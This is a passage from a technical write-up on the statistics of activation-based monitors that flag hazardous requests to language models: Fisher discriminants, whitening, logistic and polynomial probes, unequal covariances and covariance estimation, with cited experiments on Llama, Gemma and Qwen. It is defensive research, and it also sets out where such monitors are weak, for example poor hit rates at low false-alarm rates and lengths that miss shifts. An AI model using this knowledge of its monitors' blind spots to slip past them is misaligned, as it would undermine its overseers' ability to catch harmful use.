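Fisher (1938), in *The statistical utilization of multiple measurements*, showed that ordinary least-squares regression also finds the Fisher direction. If we assign one number to every example of one class and a different number to every example of the other, the weighted sum of the measurements that best predicts those numbers by least squares has weights proportional to the Fisher direction. A probe trained by least squares on labels of 0 and 1 is therefore a Fisher discriminant.

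### Whitening

In the noisy-coordinate example, the mean difference fails because it ignores that activations vary more in some directions than in others. Whitening corrects for this by multiplying every activation $x$ by a matrix $W$, chosen so that each new coordinate has variance one and no two are correlated. The covariance of $Wx$ is $W\Sigma W^\top$, so $W$ must satisfy $W\Sigma W^\top = I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. This is equivalent to $W^\top W = \Sigma^{-1}$.

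For the variances of 100 and 1, whitening divides the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second alone. The mean difference changes from (10, 3) to (1, 3), and the cloud becomes round. All directions in a round cloud are equally noisy, so the best direction is simply the one with the widest gap between the means, which is the mean difference. That is also why the plain mean difference was optimal for Liang and Li, who assumed round classes from the start. Projecting a whitened activation onto the whitened mean difference gives

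$$(W\delta)^\top(Wx) = \delta^\top W^\top W x = \delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}x,$$

which is the Fisher score. The monitor never has to whiten anything while the model is running, because the designer can fold the whole correction into the weights.

If the coordinates are correlated, one can rotate them onto the axes of the cloud and then divide each new coordinate by its standard deviation. In the earlier correlated cloud, the mean difference (3, 0) has a component of 2.12 along both the long axis and the short one. Dividing these components by the standard deviations along the two axes, 3 and 1, gives 0.71 and 2.12. The resulting vector has length 2.24, the same as the best $d'$.

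The whitening matrix isn't unique because, as Chen and Tang (2021) point out in *Classification of high-dimensional data with spiked covariance matrix structure*, whitened data stay white under any further rotation. They use the symmetric square root of $\Sigma^{-1}$, which changes the data as little as possible on average, while Brown suggests a triangular matrix that is easy to compute. The choice doesn't affect the monitor, since rotating the activation and the mean difference together leaves their dot product unchanged.

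The length of the whitened mean difference is always $\Delta$, which statisticians call the Mahalanobis distance after P. C. Mahalanobis, who began working on it in the 1920s. In the 1938 paper, Fisher explained that Mahalanobis had measured how far apart two populations are, whereas the discriminant gives the direction from one to the other. Fisher's figures for two of the iris species imply an estimated distance of about 10, so the two species' scores would hardly ever overlap.

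Whitening also gives a simple picture of what any other direction loses. Once the weights are expressed in whitened coordinates,

$$d'(w) = \Delta\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the weights and the whitened mean difference. This proves that $\Delta$ is the maximum, because a cosine cannot exceed 1. In the noisy-coordinate example, the plain mean difference is about 70 degrees off, and its sensitivity is 3.16 × 0.34 = 1.09.

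### Total or within-class covariance

So far $\Sigma$ has been the covariance within a class. A designer might instead pool benign and hazardous activations and compute the covariance around their common mean. This total covariance also includes the spread caused by the distance between the classes. If a share $\pi$ of the pooled examples is hazardous,

$$\Sigma_T = \Sigma + \pi(1-\pi)\,\delta\delta^\top.$$

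It may seem that whitening with $\Sigma_T$ would suppress the very difference the monitor is looking for. It does shrink that difference, but the best direction stays the same. Multiplying the Fisher direction by the total covariance gives

$$\Sigma_T w_F = \left(1 + \pi(1-\pi)\Delta^2\right)\delta,$$

so $\Sigma_T^{-1}\delta$ is a positive multiple of $w_F$. Fisher proved the equivalent statement for samples, and Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, state the formula for language-model activations.

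Whitening with the total covariance understates the separation between the classes. With equal numbers of benign and hazardous examples and $\Delta$ = 3.16, the mean difference has a length of only 1.69 after this whitening. A designer who took that figure for $d'$ would expect a hit rate of 26% at a 1% false-alarm rate, when the true hit rate is 80%.

### How much the mean difference can lose

The plain mean difference and the Fisher direction coincide only if $\delta$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, that is, if the hazard shifts the activations exactly along one axis of the cloud. Fan and colleagues derive this condition for standardized measurements, but the same condition applies to any covariance matrix. A perfectly round cloud always satisfies it, because every direction is an eigenvector.

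Agreement between the mean difference and Fisher's direction does not determine how good the monitor is. In the correlated cloud, shifts of (3, 3) and (3, −3) have the same length, and the mean difference is optimal for both. But the first shift runs along the noisy long axis and gives a $d'$ of 1.41, while the second runs along the short axis and gives 4.24. Designers of communication systems can choose signals that lie in the direction of least noise, as Brown recommends. A monitor's designer mostly has to work with the shift that the hazard produces, though the shift may be better at another layer.

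When the directions differ, the worst possible loss depends on the condition number $\kappa$, the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ divided by the smallest. The share of the best sensitivity that the mean difference retains is

$$\frac{d'(\delta)}{\Delta} = \frac{\delta^\top\delta}{\sqrt{(\delta^\top\Sigma\delta)(\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta)}} \;\ge\; \frac{2\sqrt{\kappa}}{1+\kappa}.$$

The lower bound comes from the Kantorovich inequality, which *A Variational Equation and Lower Bound for the Linear Least-Squares Backward Error* (2026) uses for a problem in numerical computing. The proof is short. Scale $\delta$ to length one, and let $a = \delta^\top\Sigma\delta$ and $b = \delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. These are weighted averages of the eigenvalues and of their reciprocals, with the same weights. Every eigenvalue $\lambda$ lies between the smallest, $m$, and the largest, $M$, so $(\lambda-m)(M-\lambda)$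 is never negative, which rearranges to

$$\lambda + \frac{mM}{\lambda} \le m + M.$$

Averaging over the eigenvalues gives $a + mMb \le m + M$. The sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, so $2\sqrt{mMab} \le m + M$. Solving for $1/\sqrt{ab}$ gives the bound.

The mean difference keeps at least 57% of the best $d'$ when the condition number is 10, at least 20% when it is 100, and at least 2% when it is 10,000. The worst case occurs when $\delta$ has equal components along the longest and shortest axes and none along the others. For example, with variances of 100 and 1 and a shift of (10, 10), the mean difference has a $d'$ of 1.99 and catches 37% of hazards at a 1% false-alarm rate, while the Fisher direction has a $d'$ of 10.05 and catches essentially all of them.

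However, a large condition number doesn't guarantee a large loss. With a shift of (10, 0.1) in the same cloud, both directions have a $d'$ of about 1, because nearly all the evidence lies along the noisy axis, so whitening recovers little. The loss is large when the hazard produces a big shift in a noisy direction and a smaller but more reliable shift in a quiet one.

Fan and colleagues consider a case with many dimensions, in which half the eigenvalues are ten times the other half and the shift has equal components along all the axes. The squared sensitivity of the Fisher direction is then about three times that of the mean difference. If the mean difference had a $d'$ of 2, the Fisher direction would have a $d'$ of about 3.5, and the hit rate at a 1% false-alarm rate would rise from 37% to 88%.

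All these comparisons assume that the designer knows $\Sigma$. With an estimated covariance, some or all of the advantage can disappear.

### Logistic regression

Most linear probes come from logistic regression, which never computes a covariance matrix. It assumes that the log-odds of a hazard, the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of benign use, are a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus a constant. By Bayes' rule,

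$$\log\frac{P(\text{hazard}\mid x)}{P(\text{benign}\mid x)} = \log\Lambda(x) + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is now the base rate. For Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, the right-hand side is $w_F^\top x$ plus a constant, so the assumption of logistic regression is exactly true and its weights converge to the Fisher direction as the data grow. The base rate affects only the constant. A training set that is half hazardous therefore leads to the same direction as one with a single hazard in 10,000 examples, given unlimited data. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, prove that the directions match by whitening the activations first, which reduces the problem to two round clouds.

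Fisher's discriminant and logistic regression can still give different directions on a real training set. There are often fewer labelled examples than coordinates, in which case a flat boundary can usually separate the training classes perfectly. Once it does, multiplying all the weights by a constant greater than 1 moves every sigmoid output closer to its label, so the loss keeps falling and the weights grow without limit. Their direction converges to the maximum-margin direction, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples of either class. Only those nearest examples determine it, whereas the Fisher direction depends on every example through the means and the covariance. In practice, people usually add a penalty on large weights, which keeps them finite. Sadeghi and Becker note that a trained probe approaches the maximum-margin direction as this penalty goes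 to zero, so they do not extend their results on the Fisher direction to trained logistic probes.

Marks and Tegmark see the maximum-margin direction as a weakness of logistic regression because they want the direction along which a model represents truth. If another feature varies independently of truth, and its direction is not at right angles to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts its weights away from the truth direction to reduce interference from that feature. The Fisher direction departs from the mean difference for the same reason. A monitor, however, benefits from this tilt as long as the interference stays the same after deployment. This benefit does not show whether the tilted direction is also useful for changing a model's behaviour.

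### Mass-mean probes

Marks and Tegmark brought both directions into the study of language models as "mass-mean probes". Their data were activations of the LLaMA-2 models on simple statements labeled true or false, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China". The basic mass-mean probe projects an activation onto the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements. A second version, for test data from the same distribution as the training data, multiplies this difference by the inverse covariance before projecting, and they note that this is Fisher's linear discriminant.

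Their experiments do not measure the benefit of the covariance correction, because they used the corrected probe only on held-out statements from the training dataset and the uncorrected probe only on other datasets. On those other datasets, the uncorrected probe was about as accurate as logistic regression for the two larger models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, but less accurate for the smallest, with 7 billion.

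Sadeghi and Becker made the direct comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using the activation at the last token of each text. One task was to tell true from false answers to questions, and the other was to tell positive from negative reviews. They had fewer examples than dimensions, so the estimated covariance had no inverse, and they added a constant $\lambda$ to each of its diagonal entries:

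$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\delta.$$

A very large $\lambda$ gives the mean difference, and smaller values apply more of the covariance correction. Across the six combinations of model and task, the best direction had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out examples, while the mean difference had 0.60 to 0.89. If the scores were Gaussian, $d'$ would be about 2.5 to 2.9 for the best direction and 0.4 to 1.7 for the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker chose the best $\lambda$ using the same held-out examples, which slightly favours the corrected direction, but they tried only 13 values, so this is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

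The corrected directions were also roughly 63 to 75 degrees from the mean difference. In the example with variances of 100 and 1, the angle between (10, 3) and (0.1, 3) is 71 degrees.

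## When benign and hazardous activations have different covariances

Fisher's direction is the best detector for two Gaussian classes only if both classes have the same covariance matrix, and real traffic may not satisfy that condition. Benign requests cover everything from recipes to tax law, while requests for help with a cyberattack concern a narrower subject, so hazardous activations could easily vary less in some directions and more in others. Let $\Sigma_0$ be the benign covariance and $\Sigma_1$ the hazardous one. The log-likelihood ratio is then

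$$\log\Lambda(x) = \tfrac12\left[(x-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(x-\mu_0) - (x-\mu_1)^\top\Sigma_1^{-1}(x-\mu_1)\right] + \tfrac12\log\frac{|\Sigma_0|}{|\Sigma_1|},$$

where $|\Sigma|$ is the determinant, which measures the volume of the cloud. The terms quadratic in $x$ add up to $\tfrac12 x^\top(\Sigma_0^{-1}-\Sigma_1^{-1})x$, so they no longer cancel. The best boundary is curved, and no linear monitor is the most powerful detector. Statisticians call the resulting rule quadratic discriminant analysis.

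Suppose an activation has one coordinate, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in benign use and mean 2 and standard deviation 2 in hazardous use. A value of 2 is 3.7 times as probable under hazardous use as under benign use. A value of −4 is 17 times as probable, even though it is farther from the hazardous mean than from the benign mean. The best detector therefore raises an alarm at both very high and very low values. A linear monitor can raise an alarm at only one end, but it misses few hazards here by ignoring the low end, because just 0.1% of them fall below −4.

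The loss from using a linear monitor can be much larger in many dimensions. Suppose activations have 100 independent Gaussian coordinates with mean 0 in both classes, and each coordinate has variance 1 for benign activations and 1.5 for hazardous ones. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, any linear monitor catches about 3% of hazardous activations. The likelihood ratio rises with the sum of the squared coordinates, and a threshold on that sum catches about 74% at the same false-alarm rate.

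### The ROC curve when the spreads differ

A linear score is still Gaussian within each class. As *Linear classifier design under heteroscedasticity in Linear Discriminant Analysis* (2017) sets out, its variance is $\sigma_0^2 = w^\top\Sigma_0 w$ in one class and $\sigma_1^2 = w^\top\Sigma_1 w$ in the other. Let $g = w^\top\delta$ be the gap between the mean scores. The budget $\alpha$ puts the threshold $z\sigma_0$ above the benign mean, so

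$$\text{hit rate} = \Phi\left(\frac{g - z\sigma_0}{\sigma_1}\right).$$

Now replace each rate by its Gaussian quantile, the value below which a standard Gaussian variable falls with that probability. The quantile of $\alpha$ is $-z$, so the formula becomes

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate}) = \frac{g}{\sigma_1} + \frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1}\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha).$$

On these axes, the ROC curve is a straight line whose slope is the benign standard deviation divided by the hazardous one. The three monitors below all have a gap of 2 and a benign standard deviation of 1, and differ only in their hazardous standard deviation.

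| Hazardous standard deviation | Slope | AUROC | Hit rate at 10% false alarms | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.96 | 92% | 26% | 1% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 76% | 37% | 14% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 64% | 44% | 29% |

The monitor with the highest AUROC catches the fewest hazards at false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.1%. All three lines cross at a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, where the threshold equals the hazardous mean and every monitor catches half the hazards. A stricter threshold lies above that mean, so a wider spread of hazardous scores puts more hazards above it, while at a looser threshold a wider spread leaves more of them below it.

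Unequal variances also make $d'$ ambiguous. Psychologists often estimate it at a single threshold, as the quantile of the hit rate minus the quantile of the false-alarm rate. For the monitor in the bottom row, this estimate is 1.6 at a false-alarm rate of 10% and 2.5 at 0.1%. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* warns against relying on $d'$ in human detection tasks because people's internal responses often vary more when the target is present. *Stage 2 Registered Report*, a study of visual perception, measured a median slope of 0.86 in one detection task.

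The straight line depends on Gaussian scores and can fail at low false-alarm rates. *Imagery* reanalyses an older detection experiment and estimates slopes of 0.70 and 0.55 for the experiment's two conditions at false-alarm rates above 2%, but the curves bend strongly between 0.5% and 2%. An operator who fits a line to the middle of a monitor's ROC curve and extends it to a false-alarm rate of 0.1% could make a large error.

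### The best direction for a given budget

A designer may still want a linear monitor because it is cheap. Anderson and Bahadur (1962), in *Classification into two Multivariate Normal Distributions with Different Covariance Matrices*, showed how to find the linear rule that minimizes one error rate when the other is fixed. For a monitor with budget $\alpha$, this means maximizing

$$h(w) = \frac{w^\top\delta - z\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_0w}}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_1w}},$$

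since the hit rate is $\Phi(h)$. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives

$$\delta = \frac{z}{\sigma_0}\Sigma_0w + \frac{h}{\sigma_1}\Sigma_1w, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = \left(\frac{z}{\sigma_0}\Sigma_0 + \frac{h}{\sigma_1}\Sigma_1\right)^{-1}\delta.$$

This is Fisher's formula with a weighted combination of the two covariances in place of the shared one. The weights depend on $w$ itself, so the designer cannot simply read off the answer. When the best hit rate is at least 50%, it is enough to try

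$$w_\lambda = \left((1-\lambda)\Sigma_0 + \lambda\Sigma_1\right)^{-1}\delta$$

for values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and keep the one that catches the most hazards within the budget.

At a hit rate of 50%, $h$ is zero, so $\Sigma_1$ drops out and the best direction is $\Sigma_0^{-1}\delta$. *Linear Time Clustering for High Dimensional Mixtures of Gaussian Clouds* (2017) gives a condition that helps explain why. Each class mean has an ellipse of equal density around it that just touches the monitor's flat boundary, and the boundary is best when both ellipses touch it at the same point. At a 50% hit rate, the boundary passes through the hazardous mean, so the hazardous ellipse shrinks to a point. Its shape no longer matters, because any flat boundary through the mean of a Gaussian class cuts that class in half.

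When the hit rate is below 50%, $h$ is negative and so is the weight on $\Sigma_1$. The best direction then leans toward directions in which hazardous activations vary most, because most of the hazards the monitor catches are extreme. Several directions may satisfy the equation, so the designer has to compare their hit rates.

For a numerical example, let the hazard shift each of two uncorrelated coordinates by 3. The variances are 1 and 9 in benign use and 9 and 1 among hazards. The designer could invert the benign covariance, the average of the two, or the hazardous covariance:

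| Covariance inverted | Direction | AUROC | Hit rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | (9, 1) | 0.85 | 62% |
| Average | (1, 1) | 0.91 | 33% |
| Hazardous | (1, 9) | 0.85 | 0.03% |

The direction computed from the average covariance has the highest AUROC of any direction. This is true for Gaussian classes in general, because AUROC depends on the gap divided by $\sqrt{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_1^2}$, and maximizing that ratio is Fisher's problem with $\Sigma_0+\Sigma_1$ as the covariance. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, using the benign covariance instead nearly doubles the hit rate, and the exact optimum is less than half a percentage point better still. At 30%, the average covariance does better, catching 92% of hazards compared with 82% for the benign covariance.

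### What benign traffic can supply

This result is useful for building monitors because benign traffic is more plentiful than examples of a rare hazard. Estimating $\Sigma_0$ takes only benign activations. Hazardous activations are needed only to estimate their mean, which takes far fewer examples than estimating a whole covariance matrix.

The benign covariance can matter more than the hazardous one even when it isn't exactly the right matrix to use. If the two classes have similar spreads along the chosen direction, the weights on $\Sigma_0$ and $\Sigma_1$ are in the ratio $z$ to $h$. For a monitor that catches 80% of hazards at a false-alarm rate of 1%, that ratio is 2.33 to 0.84, so the benign matrix gets 73% of the weight. For one that catches 95% at a false-alarm rate of 10%, the benign matrix gets 44%.

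Logistic regression can give the same direction. When the covariances differ, the proportion of hazards in the training set can change the direction of its weights as well as the constant. Glasserman and Li (2021), in *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance*, hold the number of examples in the rare class fixed and let the common class grow without limit. The weights of an unpenalized logistic regression then converge to a vector that depends on the rare examples only through their mean. If the common class is Gaussian, that vector is $\Sigma_0^{-1}\delta$.

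They interpret the limit as protection against a worst case. The worst case is the distribution that has the observed mean of the rare, hazardous class but is otherwise as close as possible to the common, benign class in relative entropy, which makes the two hard to tell apart. The limiting weights give the Neyman-Pearson detector for that distribution. If benign activations are Gaussian, the worst case is a Gaussian with the hazardous mean and the benign covariance. The detector may be too cautious if real hazards look quite different from this worst case.

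The fitted weight converged quickly to its limit of 0.50 in their one-dimensional simulation, which had two rare examples, at 0 and 1, and a standard Gaussian common class. It averaged 0.86 with 10 common examples, 0.53 with 100 and 0.50 with 1,000. But activations have thousands of dimensions, and the theorem requires common examples on every side of each rare one, which could take an enormous number of common examples.

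The usual penalty on large weights is another obstacle. Glasserman and Li cite a result that penalized weights shrink to zero as the imbalance grows. With a squared penalty added to the average loss, the weight vector ends up pointing along the mean difference and loses the covariance correction. A designer with many benign examples and a few hazardous ones could avoid this by computing $\Sigma_0^{-1}\delta$ directly.

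Glasserman and Li also tested a family of loss functions in which a parameter $\lambda$ controls the weight on the rare class's covariance, as in the formula for $w_\lambda$. Logistic regression corresponds to $\lambda$ near 0 under extreme class imbalance. They used US mortgage data, with borrowers who defaulted within two years as the rare class. With thresholds set to catch 99% of defaulters, $\lambda = 0.9$ had the lowest false-alarm rate in nine of eleven years. In 2012 it wrongly flagged 58% of good borrowers, compared with 67% for logistic regression. At low false-alarm rates, small values of $\lambda$ did better, as the Gaussian theory would suggest.

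### Alarms on anything unusual

One-class detection goes further and uses no hazardous examples to choose its score. The designer whitens activations with the benign mean and covariance and raises an alarm when the whitened vector is too long. Its squared length is

$$(x-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(x-\mu_0),$$

which is the benign half of the quadratic log-likelihood ratio, apart from a factor of one half. Leaving out the hazardous half amounts to assuming that hazards are equally likely everywhere. The detector therefore flags whatever is rare in benign use, including harmless requests that happen to be unusual.

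Whitened length ignores direction, so it detects mean shifts poorly in high dimensions. Suppose a hazard shifts the mean by a squared whitened distance of $\Delta^2 = 10$ and leaves the covariance unchanged, in an activation space of 4,096 dimensions. For benign Gaussian activations, the squared length is the sum of 4,096 squared standard Gaussian variables, so it has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \times 4096}$, or about 90.5. The hazard raises the mean squared length by 10, which is only 0.11 standard deviations. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a threshold on the length catches about 1.4% of hazards, compared with 1% for random alarms. The Fisher direction has a $d'$ of 3.16 and catches 80% at the same false-alarm rate.

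All 4,096 coordinates add noise to the length, including those the hazard doesn't affect. To catch 80% of hazards using the length, $\Delta$ must be about 17. The length works much better when hazards spread more widely than benign activations in many directions. In the earlier example with 100 coordinates, the squared length is the best possible score, and the hazard has no mean difference for a directed test to detect.

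Rachmil, Betser and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs*, applied the method to company rules, such as a limit on the discounts a customer-service model may offer. They whitened the activation at the last token of each conversation, with a transform fitted only to conversations that complied with the rules. They tested the detector on DynaBench, a benchmark with 12 categories of policy. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the hit rate and the share of alarms that are real, was 74.3% with activations from Llama-3.1-8B and 82.2% with those from Qwen2.5-7B. The best previous result was 73.1%, from DynaGuard-8B, a language model fine-tuned on the benchmark's 60,000 training examples.

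Rachmil and colleagues computed the length from only the 15 directions in which compliant activations varied most. A length summed over thousands of dimensions might not have worked as well. If a shift of $\Delta^2 = 10$ lay entirely within 15 dimensions, the length would detect about 23% of hazards at a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with 1.4% over thousands of dimensions. But keeping only these 15 directions discards those in which compliant activations vary little, where even a small shift can be strong evidence. The researchers had little alternative, because they fitted each whitening matrix to fewer than 80 compliant conversations, too few to estimate the variance in every direction.

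Whitening worked better with a separate matrix for each of the 12 categories (AUROC 0.84) than with a single matrix for all of them (0.67). Compliant activations presumably vary more when the conversations cover different subjects, so a violation within one subject stands out less.

The detector still depends partly on hazardous examples, because Rachmil and colleagues used labelled violations to choose the layer and threshold for each category. They chose the threshold that maximized the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, so their F1 scores do not measure how many violations the detector would catch at a low false-alarm rate.

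### What a curved boundary gains

A full quadratic monitor needs a weight for every pair of coordinates. Activations in Gemma-3-27B have 5,376 coordinates, so the monitor needs about 14.5 million weights, compared with 5,376 for a linear monitor. The designer has to estimate these weights from data, and the estimation errors can outweigh the benefit of using a quadratic monitor.

*A Large Dimensional Study of Regularized Discriminant Analysis* (Elkhalil, Kammoun and colleagues, 2017) compares linear and quadratic discriminants for Gaussian classes as the number of dimensions and the number of training examples grow in proportion. Both discriminants add a constant to stabilize the estimated covariances. The linear rule can use a mean difference of fixed size, but the quadratic rule can't, because the noise from estimating each class's covariance separately overwhelms that difference. If the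 true covariances differ in only a few directions, the quadratic rule does no better than chance. It can outperform the linear rule when the covariances differ substantially in many directions, because the linear rule ignores the difference in covariance.

They also find that if one class has many more training examples than the other, the quadratic rule eventually puts every observation in the same class. That would be a problem for a rare hazard, though setting the threshold on held-out benign scores might correct it.

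Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, reduce the number of weights with what they call a truncated polynomial classifier. For an activation $x$, the score is

$$w_0 + w^\top x + \sum_{k=2}^{5}\sum_{r=1}^{64} c_{k,r}\,(u_{k,r}^\top x)^k.$$

The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe. Each later term projects the activation onto 64 learned directions, raises the projections to the power $k$ and adds them up with learned weights $c_{k,r}$. The squared terms can represent a difference between two inverse covariances if that difference has rank at most 64. Oldfield and colleagues fit the linear probe first, then add one degree at a time, freezing the terms they have already fitted. An operator can therefore stop computing after any degree and still have a working monitor.

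They trained the classifiers to recognize harmful prompts on WildGuardMix, a dataset with 86,800 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts, many of them written to evade detection. Each prompt's activation was an average over its tokens. The comparison included a probe with only squared terms and a small neural network with about as many weights as the polynomial. F1 scores on the test set, in percent, were:

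| Model monitored | Linear | Squared terms only | Neural network | Polynomial, degree 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.0 | 88.8 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 85.5 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.7 | 87.1 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.2 | 84.8 | 83.8 | 84.5 |

The polynomial beats the linear probe by 0.04 to 1.35 points. These average gains are small compared with the 9 to 13 points that every kind of monitor lost on the test set relative to validation data from the same source as the training data. Gains on some hazards were larger. On Gemma, the polynomial was almost 10 points more accurate than the linear probe for prompts about individuals' private information and for those involving social stereotypes.

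F1 depends on the share of harmful prompts in the test set and is a poor guide to performance at low false-alarm rates. Oldfield and colleagues also report hit and false-alarm rates for the Gemma monitors when they apply them to other datasets without changing the threshold. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, the linear probe caught 79% of toxic prompts with a false-alarm rate of 12.5%, and the polynomial caught 82% with a false-alarm rate of 8.0%. On a set of moderation examples from OpenAI, the linear probe caught 85% and the polynomial 90%, both with a false-alarm rate of about 32%. Oldfield and colleagues attribute many of these false alarms to differences in how the datasets define harm. These false-alarm rates are far higher than an operator could accept for most purposes, and the results don't show which monitor would be better at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

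The experiments do not show that unequal covariances cause the gains. Curved boundaries also help when activations are not Gaussian, for instance when they have heavy tails.

The degree-5 polynomial for Gemma has 1,381,889 weights, 257 times as many as the linear probe. That is still about 0.005% of the model's 27 billion parameters, and most prompts don't need all of the weights. If the monitor computes the higher terms only when the lower ones leave it uncertain, it often performs as well as the full polynomial while using, on average, slightly more compute than the linear probe. The need for training data may be harder to reduce. A rare hazard may have only a few dozen examples, and Oldfield and colleagues did not test their classifiers on small datasets, where they expect overfitting to require stronger penalties on the weights.

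## Estimating the covariance from limited data

The Fisher direction depends on the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, so a designer has to estimate that matrix from labelled activations. The usual estimate is the sample covariance $\hat\Sigma$ of all $n$ examples from both classes, after subtracting each example's class mean. Llama-3.1-8B has activations of length 4,096, so its covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Even if each entry is fairly accurate, the inverse can be badly wrong.

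### Errors in the smallest eigenvalues

The Fisher direction's weight on each principal axis of the cloud is the mean difference along that axis divided by the variance along it. Underestimating a variance therefore changes the weight more than overestimating it by the same amount. If the true variance is 1, an estimate of 1.9 roughly halves the weight, while an estimate of 0.1 multiplies it by ten.

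*A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices* (Ledoit and Wolf, 2004) shows that the largest eigenvalues of a sample covariance matrix are biased upward and the smallest downward. The smallest eigenvalue is the variance along whichever direction the sample happens to vary least, so it partly reflects chance. New activations tend to vary more along that direction than the training examples did.

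The bias can be severe even when there are more examples than coordinates. Suppose the true variance is one in every direction. With $n$ examples and $p$ coordinates, both large, the sample eigenvalues range from about $(1-\sqrt{p/n})^2$ to $(1+\sqrt{p/n})^2$. For 4,096 coordinates and 8,192 examples, the range is 0.09 to 2.9. With only 4,500 examples, it is 0.002 to 3.8, and inverting the sample covariance matrix gives some directions about 470 times the weight they should have.

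### The cost of estimating the covariance

Wang and Jiang (2018), in *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis*, calculated how much accuracy Fisher's rule loses in this way. They assume Gaussian classes with a shared covariance and let $n$ and $p$ grow together at a fixed ratio, with $n$ above $p$. If the designer knows the class means and estimates only the covariance, the sensitivity approaches

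$$d' = \Delta\sqrt{1-\frac{p}{n}}.$$

The factor comes from two properties of the inverse of a sample covariance. For large $n$ and $p$, their averages are approximately

$$E\big[\hat\Sigma^{-1}\big] \approx \frac{\Sigma^{-1}}{1-p/n}, \qquad E\big[\hat\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma\hat\Sigma^{-1}\big] \approx \frac{\Sigma^{-1}}{(1-p/n)^3}.$$

The gap between the mean scores is $\delta^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, or about $\Delta^2/(1-p/n)$. The variance of the score is $\delta^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma\hat\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, or about $\Delta^2/(1-p/n)^3$. Dividing the gap by the square root of the variance gives the formula. With twice as many examples as coordinates, the estimation errors double the gap but multiply the standard deviation by 2.8. In whitened coordinates, the estimated direction is then 45 degrees from the true one.

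We can apply this to the earlier example with one noisy coordinate, where the variances were 100 and 1 and the hazard shifted the two coordinates by 10 and 3. If we add 4,094 coordinates with variance 1 and the same mean in both classes, $\Delta$ is still 3.16 and the plain mean difference still has a $d'$ of 1.09, because the new coordinates carry no information. But a designer who doesn't know which coordinates matter has to estimate the covariance of all 4,096.

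| Examples | $d'$ of the estimated Fisher direction | Hit rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 3.16 | 80% |
| 40,960 | 3.00 | 75% |
| 16,384 | 2.74 | 66% |
| 8,192 | 2.24 | 46% |
| 5,000 | 1.34 | 16% |
| 4,500 | 0.95 | 8% |

With 4,500 examples, whitening does worse than the mean difference, which catches 11% of hazards.

The loss doesn't depend on the shape of the cloud. Even if the cloud is perfectly round and whitening has nothing to correct, the estimated Fisher direction loses the same share of its sensitivity, whereas the mean difference loses none. In general, if the mean difference retains a share $r$ of the best sensitivity, inverting the sample covariance pays off only when

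$$n > \frac{p}{1-r^2}.$$

In the example, $r$ is 0.34, so the break-even point is about 4,650 examples. If the mean difference retained 90% of the best sensitivity, the break-even point would be more than 21,500 examples.

### Estimating the means as well

The class means also come from data. With $n_0$ benign and $n_1$ hazardous examples, Wang and Jiang's result becomes

$$d' = \frac{\Delta^2\sqrt{1-p/n}}{\sqrt{\Delta^2 + p/n_0 + p/n_1}}.$$

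With 4,096 examples of each class, $d'$ falls from 2.24 to 2.04 and the hit rate falls from 46% to 39%. The drop is much larger when hazardous examples are scarce. If only 100 of the 8,192 examples are hazardous, $d'$ falls to 0.99 and the hit rate to 9%.

More benign data can fix only part of the problem, because the hazardous mean has to be estimated from hazardous examples. With 100 of them, the hit rate is just 18% even if the covariance and benign mean are known perfectly. In whitened coordinates, each of the 4,096 components of the estimated hazardous mean has an error variance of 1/100, so the squared length of the total error is about 41. The squared length of the true mean difference is 10, so the estimated difference is mostly noise. Estimating the hazardous mean still takes fewer examples than estimating the covariance. A hit rate of 75% takes about 3,700 hazardous examples if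 only the hazardous mean is unknown, and about 41,000 examples if only the covariance is unknown.

In the example, the plain mean difference is less sensitive to these errors because the noisy coordinate already dominates its score. With 100 examples of each class, its $d'$ is about 1.07. Knowing the covariance exactly but estimating both means from the same 200 examples would give a $d'$ of 1.04.

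Unequal class sizes also bias the textbook threshold, which lies halfway between the classes. Wang and Jiang derive a correction, but an operator who sets the threshold from held-out benign scores doesn't need it.

### Fewer examples than coordinates

Many hazard datasets have fewer examples than an activation has coordinates. Subtracting the two class means from $n$ examples leaves at most $n-2$ linearly independent deviations. With 1,000 examples and 4,096 coordinates, the sample variance is exactly zero in at least 3,098 independent directions. The sample covariance matrix is therefore singular, meaning it has no inverse, because inverting it would require dividing by these zero variances.

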